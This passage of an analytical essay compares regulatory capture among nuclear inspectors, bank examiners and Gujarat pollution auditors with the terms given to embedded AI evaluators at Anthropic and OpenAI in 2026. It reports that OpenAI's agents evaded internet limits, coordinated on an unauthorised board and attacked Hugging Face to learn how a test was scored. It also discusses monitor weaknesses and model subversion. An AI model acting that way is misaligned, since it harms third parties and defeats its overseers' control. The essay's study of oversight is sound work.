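Managers must also assess each inspector's objectivity in writing every year. The current policy's criteria sensibly include independently checking the plant's claims. They also include avoiding personal opinions, which is harder to reconcile with skepticism. The version in GAO's report went further and counted support for management's final decisions as a sign of objectivity, so a captured inspector would have scored well if the managers had also been captured.

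In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can start fires. A manager stopped the tests the same day. The stated concern was inadequate procedures, but the agency later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures. The Inspector General found that the halt had added about $377,000 in costs. Rotating resident inspectors would not have prevented this, because the managers in the meeting were not resident inspectors.

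Managers also decide how much inspectors inspect. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing improved industry performance and direction from Congress and the White House. The cuts may be justified, but they limit what even a perfectly independent inspector can find.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

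The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks, had a similar problem with its culture. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim's internal report described staff who were afraid to contradict their bosses and too deferential to the banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some turned out to be disruptive.

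The report relied on interviews, so it can't show how common the problem was or whether examiners based outside the banks behaved better. But the Fed, which commissioned it, had little reason to want such a harsh verdict. If capture can begin within three weeks, a limit of several years is far too long to prevent it.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She says that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The Fed replied that it had dismissed her solely for poor performance and categorically rejected her allegations about its supervision.

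Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In September 2014, the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, a senior Fed official called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After Fed staff questioned Goldman about the deal, one of them worried about putting the bank on the defensive.

The recordings are good evidence of a deferential manner, although Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. They are weaker evidence about why the Fed dismissed her. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, so no trial tested either side's account. The Fed employed her for only seven months, which gave her little time to influence a bank.

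### Jobs on the other side

Examiners may also go easy on a bank because they hope to work there. US law bars certain senior examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from accepting pay from a bank they supervised. Congress introduced this rule in 2004, after the public learned that the federal examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington had taken a job at the bank.

The prospect of a job can also make regulators stricter. A bank or law firm might hire a regulator who has been helpful, but it might also want one who has shown skill at finding violations. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Their results mostly fit the second explanation, because lawyers with better career prospects pursued cases more aggressively. But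 they also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who later joined firms that defended the agency's targets.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people moved both into and out of bank regulation when enforcement was intense. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs, and suggests that banks value people who understand strict rules. Lucca worked at the New York Fed, so he had some stake in the answer. The data show when people moved, which is only indirect evidence of how they treated a future employer.

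Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found the opposite for patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The results probably differ because a firm that wants a patent benefits immediately from a lenient examiner, while a firm that defends clients in court needs someone who knows how to build a case.

None of these studies tests the one-year bar. A much longer or broader bar could discourage skilled people from becoming examiners. For AI evaluators, Charnock and colleagues instead suggest a waiting period before they can join a developer's *competitors*. That would protect trade secrets, but wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of a job at the company under review.

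Better evidence on rotation comes from banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) relies on the fact that the law sets this schedule, so a bank in trouble can't choose the easier examiner. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied the same rules. The paper found no sign that the revolving door explained the difference, which seemed to have more to do with state examiners' concern for the local economy. So an examiner's employer can affect ratings even when the examiner isn't hoping for a job at a bank, and alternating between examiners from two employers makes that effect visible.

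### Who pays the auditor

Unlike any of this research on inspectors and examiners, the trial in Gujarat changed how auditors got their work and then measured the effect. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state pollution board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could easily lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and fees were often too low to cover the cost of proper measurements.

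In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe how they worked with the board to reform this system. Their two-year trial covered 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for the reform, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so factories could no longer shop for a lenient one.
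- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check. Auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers rather than measuring carelessly. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement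 didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory past about 8% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which fits the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

This is stronger evidence about capture than any of the other cases provide. Factories were randomly assigned to the reform, the researchers measured pollution independently, and the reform produced a result in the world, the fourth level of effect.

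### Which part of the reform worked

The trial shows that the whole package worked but can't show how much each part contributed. The first three changes began together at the same factories. An auditor might have become honest because the factory could no longer fire him, because the fee now covered a real test, or because a technician might expose a made-up number. The accuracy bonus came later, but all the auditors in the reformed system became eligible for it at the same time, so any improvement in the second year could also reflect more experience or a greater fear of back-checks.

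A different design could have tested the three changes separately. Assigning each change independently would create 2³ = 8 combinations, with about 59 of the 473 factories in each. Researchers could still estimate the average effect of back-checks by comparing all the factories that had them with all those that didn't, roughly 236 on each side. It would be harder to learn whether the effect of one change depends on another, such as whether central payment achieves little if nobody checks the work, because that would require comparing much smaller groups.

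The trial provides no evidence that copying only the cheapest part of its design would work. A developer that pays its evaluators through an independent fund but still chooses them has left out random assignment. If it also gives no outsider a chance to repeat the tests, it has left out the back-checks.

More inspection alone isn't a reliable substitute. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, describes another trial in Gujarat, in which the board roughly doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves, so the inspectors evidently had a good idea of where to look. Random selection helps when someone might otherwise choose a friendly auditor, but it can waste an expert's time when the task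 is to find the worst problem.

### What AI evaluators lack

The Gujarat auditors could not punish anyone themselves, but they reported to a board that could close a factory. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because factory owners feared the board would act on them. An NRC inspector or a bank examiner also works for an agency with legal powers. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract with the developer may report just as honestly but have much less effect.

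The auditors also had a fixed standard, a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, so a second technician could repeat a measurement and show that the first was wrong. Parts of an AI evaluation can be checked in the same way. A second team could measure what share of a company's AI agents its monitors cover, or repeat an attack on a safeguard. But no instrument can settle whether the risk of sabotage is "very low" or "low". Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team on such judgements might only teach them to guess what the other team will say.

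Random assignment would be difficult too, because it needs enough auditors to choose from. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to carry out embedded assessments. If only two could do the work, a developer would still get the one it preferred half the time.

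## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

METR, a nonprofit and one of the few organisations able to do embedded assessments, worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had privately considered it plausible since August that it had met the threshold. In November OpenAI agreed to admit METR and three other groups, on much narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

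### How the evaluators got in

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Charnock and colleagues call the exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

In July, OpenAI's agents got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let evaluators from METR and Redwood Research work at the company for six days to find out what the agents had done. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

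The investigators learned a lot in six days despite serious limits. They couldn't query the model involved or look at the relevant infrastructure data themselves, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research argues, correctly, that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could have caught it only by looking at that particular test in those weeks, with time to read what the agents were writing to each other. Charnock and colleagues also describe a more modest benefit that seems much more certain. Evaluators who know a company's systems and have already agreed terms with it can start work sooner when something goes wrong.

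At the end of July, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Any agreement to slow down needs someone to check that the companies comply, and an evaluator with inside access could do that.

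In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei said Anthropic would provide this access whether or not its competitors did. On September 12 Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

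Later that month, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of them as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone the access an employee has, so it matters which of the two promises a company claims to be fulfilling.

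On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

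### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Their tasks differ considerably, and one of the four is hardly acting as a skeptic.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate "subversion", which means a model trying to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. The company's side of the argument consists of four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

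- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An evaluator could refute any of these with one good counterexample, but confirming them is much harder. Suppose, in an invented case, that Apollo reads a random sample of 10,000 internal sessions and finds no attempt at subversion. It could then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

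3 / 10,000 = 0.03%.

If the company ran a million such sessions, up to 300 could still contain an attempt. This limit would not hold if OpenAI chose the sessions or left out a whole type of internal use. An evaluator testing such a claim therefore needs to choose what it examines.

Apollo seems to have run into this problem already. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account of how OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive final report would be honest and more useful than false reassurance, but it would do little to confirm or refute OpenAI's four claims.

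METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model at relevant points during training. It also gets the records from OpenAI's monitors, so it can look for failures the company's own tests missed. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a further test of the monitors.

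Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, the shortest of the pilots with a published length. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests reliably detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly). It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and read the models' unedited reasoning.

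However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because outsiders know least about the models a company has not released. The Hugging Face attack came from internal models. If Transluce found a similar danger in December, it could tell the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI but not the public.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he is probably right. OpenAI may benefit greatly from expert help with debugging, but that help isn't an independent check. Mowshowitz also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire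 turned it down. Goodfire could not have remained an outside evaluator if it had accepted, and refusing that much money is good evidence that it values its independence.

### The terms compared

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, organise their recommendations around seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, how they publish, and what happens to serious concerns. The table compares most of their answers with the terms at the two companies.

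| | Charnock and colleagues recommend | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Teams with enough expertise, from several organisations if necessary | Six from METR, besides other evaluators | Six from Apollo Research, besides three other groups |
| Systems | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment | Nearly the same tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, tests and monitors |
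| Contact with staff | The same access as employees doing similar work | METR interviewed about 15 people for its longest assessment | Apollo Research may talk freely only with approved employees |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | Independence from the developer | None to METR, which gets free use of models | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
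| Redactions | A narrow right covering sensitive information | In METR's November assessment, any non-public information | Non-public information, but for Apollo Research not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Conflicts of interest | Vetting and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards | No equity in the company or dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods |
| Disputes and concerns | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body | METR may reveal that the company made redactions and whether its findings depend on them | For Transluce, a company contact, then executives and the safety committee |

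Anthropic's arrangement comes closer than OpenAI's to the recommendations on access and duration. A longer stay is particularly valuable because the evaluator can recheck a weakness after the company says it has fixed it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

Anthropic's redaction terms look worse than they first appear. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove any non-public information, which includes almost everything that an embedded evaluator sees and an outsider doesn't, so METR could end up publishing a conclusion without most of the reasons for it.

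One clear strength of OpenAI's terms for Transluce is that the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI has said the committee can delay a release, so Transluce's evidence should reach people with the authority to act on it, even if the public never sees it.

Contract terms for outside evaluators have also improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes earlier contracts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain what they had been unable to do. Transluce now has editorial control and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo may also describe the limits on its work. These are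 significant gains because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see are much less likely to mistake a narrow finding for a general one.

### Whether METR is independent enough

METR's unpaid work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI seem to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on payment easily. Accenture's case is more doubtful because large consulting firms often do other work for technology companies. If it does significant other business with Anthropic, it would fail another of the Forum's conditions.

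METR depends on AI developers for access to their models. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use. No single one of these companies could put METR out of business, but a developer that stopped cooperating could end some of its most important research. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial condition, but whether it meets the operational one is debatable.

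Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

He is right about authority. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. His argument about independence is weaker than it sounds, because accountants' rules depend on having plenty of other qualified accountants available. Someone who knows how to find sabotage by AI agents has quite likely worked, studied or lived with people at the laboratories. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave only independent evaluators who can't find much. A better remedy is to have a second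 group, with different personal ties and a different funder, repeat part of the work.

### Approved employees and no Slack

The most persistent complaint about OpenAI's pilots is that evaluators have too little access to its employees. Apollo's terms require the evaluators to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and is not on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, and said employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing".

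OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and request an official statement about something they learn informally.

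Apollo needs either an official statement or independent evidence before it can publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend in October. If Apollo has access to the monitor's logs, it can check the claim and publish it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could report that it asked for a statement, didn't get one, and is less sure of its conclusion as a result, but it couldn't tell readers that the monitor had been off.

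There are decent reasons for some of these rules. Employees can misremember, and an offhand remark shouldn't become a published finding without a check. Evaluators can also leak secrets accidentally. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public AI models. After that, a developer would be careless to give outsiders access to everything. However, Charnock and colleagues note that working on the company's premises allows stronger physical security than working remotely.

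But a list of approved employees is a poor way to protect secrets. It restricts who may speak rather than what they may discuss, so it could allow a manager who knows valuable secrets to talk and block a junior engineer who knows only that a monitor often fails. Under this rule, the company also learns who wanted to talk. That would discourage people anywhere, and is likely to discourage them more at a company that had just dismissed METR's technical contact.

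Access to Slack is a harder question because full access would expose personal matters and commercial secrets unrelated to safety. But internal messages, unlike interviews, show what people thought before they knew an evaluator would ask. A reasonable compromise would be access to the channels used for safety, monitoring and incidents, with a right to request others. OpenAI could grant that without waiting for an industry standard.

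Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics agree, so Altman's September promise remains unfulfilled. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which they plausibly do, and didn't mention Altman's promise. OpenAI could easily have said so if it meant to keep that larger promise, but it describes the pilots as a first phase, so it would be fairer to judge it again after the next round.

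### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's longest and most consequential placement ran from August 12 to October 29, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 28 person-weeks of work, compared with three in March.

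The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They also examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staff numbers and how much employees used AI.

Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they rose afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

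The interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no acceleration. But it reflects only the uncertainty within one method of analysis, and other methods gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

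Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, though evidently not all, held this view. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, summarises the result as the company developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, which is a broader claim because METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Tasks with clear answers are the easiest to score, and they may also be the ones on which AI is improving fastest.

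METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Its tentative guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, then 80% of the increase is 0.8, and without AI's help the pace would have been 1.2. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by

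2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

So a company's overall progress could double while AI's own contribution stayed below a factor of two. Two people with the same figures could disagree about whether the company had crossed a threshold of two if one applied it to overall progress and the other to AI's contribution.

### The evidence readers can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

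Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. If the hidden evidence shows how the company sped up its research, publishing it could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was investigating. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell which kind was redacted. They have to rely on METR's assurance that the redactions don't misrepresent its conclusions.

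They have some grounds for doing so. METR said which conclusions depended on hidden evidence and acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain even with full access to the data, so someone else might have read the same evidence differently. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted material could check METR's reading, as the technicians in Gujarat checked the pollution auditors. This would take Anthropic some time but sacrifice very little secrecy, since nothing would be revealed to competitors.

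### What Anthropic had told the public

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

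METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the public sentence, even if literally true, gave readers no hint that the company itself thought the opposite was plausible.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. Unlike Anthropic, they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both views can be correct because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

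An outsider could not have made this comparison, because it required reading the private version. METR's review of the February report gives a rough idea of how much the extra access added. METR criticized the section on automated research for relying on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. At that point METR could say that the argument was poor but not how fast Anthropic was really going, though by November it could give a figure for this.

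This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, since the evaluator, company and subject were the same. But METR had more time in the autumn, and the speed-up was probably easier to see after another six months of data.

### Did METR cause the announcement?

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The policy applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

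The timing makes it look likely that METR influenced Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic was going to make the announcement on a random day in the six months after its August report, the chance of it falling in the five days after METR's publication was about 5 in 184, or under 3%.

If AI really was speeding up the company's research, the same data could also have led METR to its finding and Anthropic to its decision, without luck or persuasion. Lawyers and bankers also largely determine the schedule of securities filings. The five-day interval isn't very meaningful either, because Anthropic had to read METR's report before publication to redact it. Any influence could have begun weeks earlier, during interviews or the first discussion of a draft.

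Anthropic's stated reason also counts somewhat against METR's influence. METR thought it plausible that existing models had crossed the threshold by July. If this had persuaded Anthropic, the company would probably have mentioned the evidence from existing models, but it specifically declined to rely on it. Still, Anthropic might have preferred a forecast about future models because it could then accept the consequences of the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

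Anthropic was also close to this conclusion before METR's placement could have had much effect. In August it had privately called a factor above two plausible, and in September Amodei named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. METR probably affected the timing or wording of Anthropic's announcement more than whether it would ever make one. That influence is at least as likely to have come through publicity as through persuasion. Once a respected evaluator had said publicly that the company might have crossed its own threshold, investors would want to know the company's position and would look for it in a securities filing.

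Dated drafts would show fairly well how much METR influenced Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic was planning in early August to declare the threshold met by the end of the year, METR changed the date by a few weeks at most. If Anthropic still wrote in an October draft that it hadn't met the threshold, and changed the wording after a meeting with METR, then METR deserves much more credit.

OpenAI has already shown how a company can make such influence easier to trace. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, it asked outside assessors to review its tests of whether someone could retrain the models for dangerous purposes. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a similar response after every embedded assessment, and then to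 report on their progress. If Anthropic had done this in November, readers would rely much less on dates to guess what influence the evaluators had.

The announcement is a decision about how Anthropic classifies its own progress, whatever part METR played in it. It would change outcomes only if it led to stronger safeguards or slower development than the company would otherwise have chosen.

METR's main finding was also not a severe test of its independence. Amodei was already arguing in public that AI development was becoming dangerously fast, and a figure of two supported his argument. Rapid progress is also not obviously bad news for a company preparing to sell shares. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from METR saying publicly that Anthropic's wording had been too reassuring.

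### Auditors by the end of the year

The White House has since set deadlines for the Accord's promises. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, so they can't yet know which expertise they will need. A firm that is good at verifying paperwork may be bad at judging whether a monitor would catch a deceptive agent. METR may have the opposite problem, since its skills don't obviously include checking a large company's internal controls. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

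The companies also appear to be hiring the auditors themselves, an arrangement that worked badly for Gujarat's factories until researchers changed it. The Accord is also voluntary, whereas Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee a good auditor, but it means a developer can't legally stop being audited after an unwelcome report.
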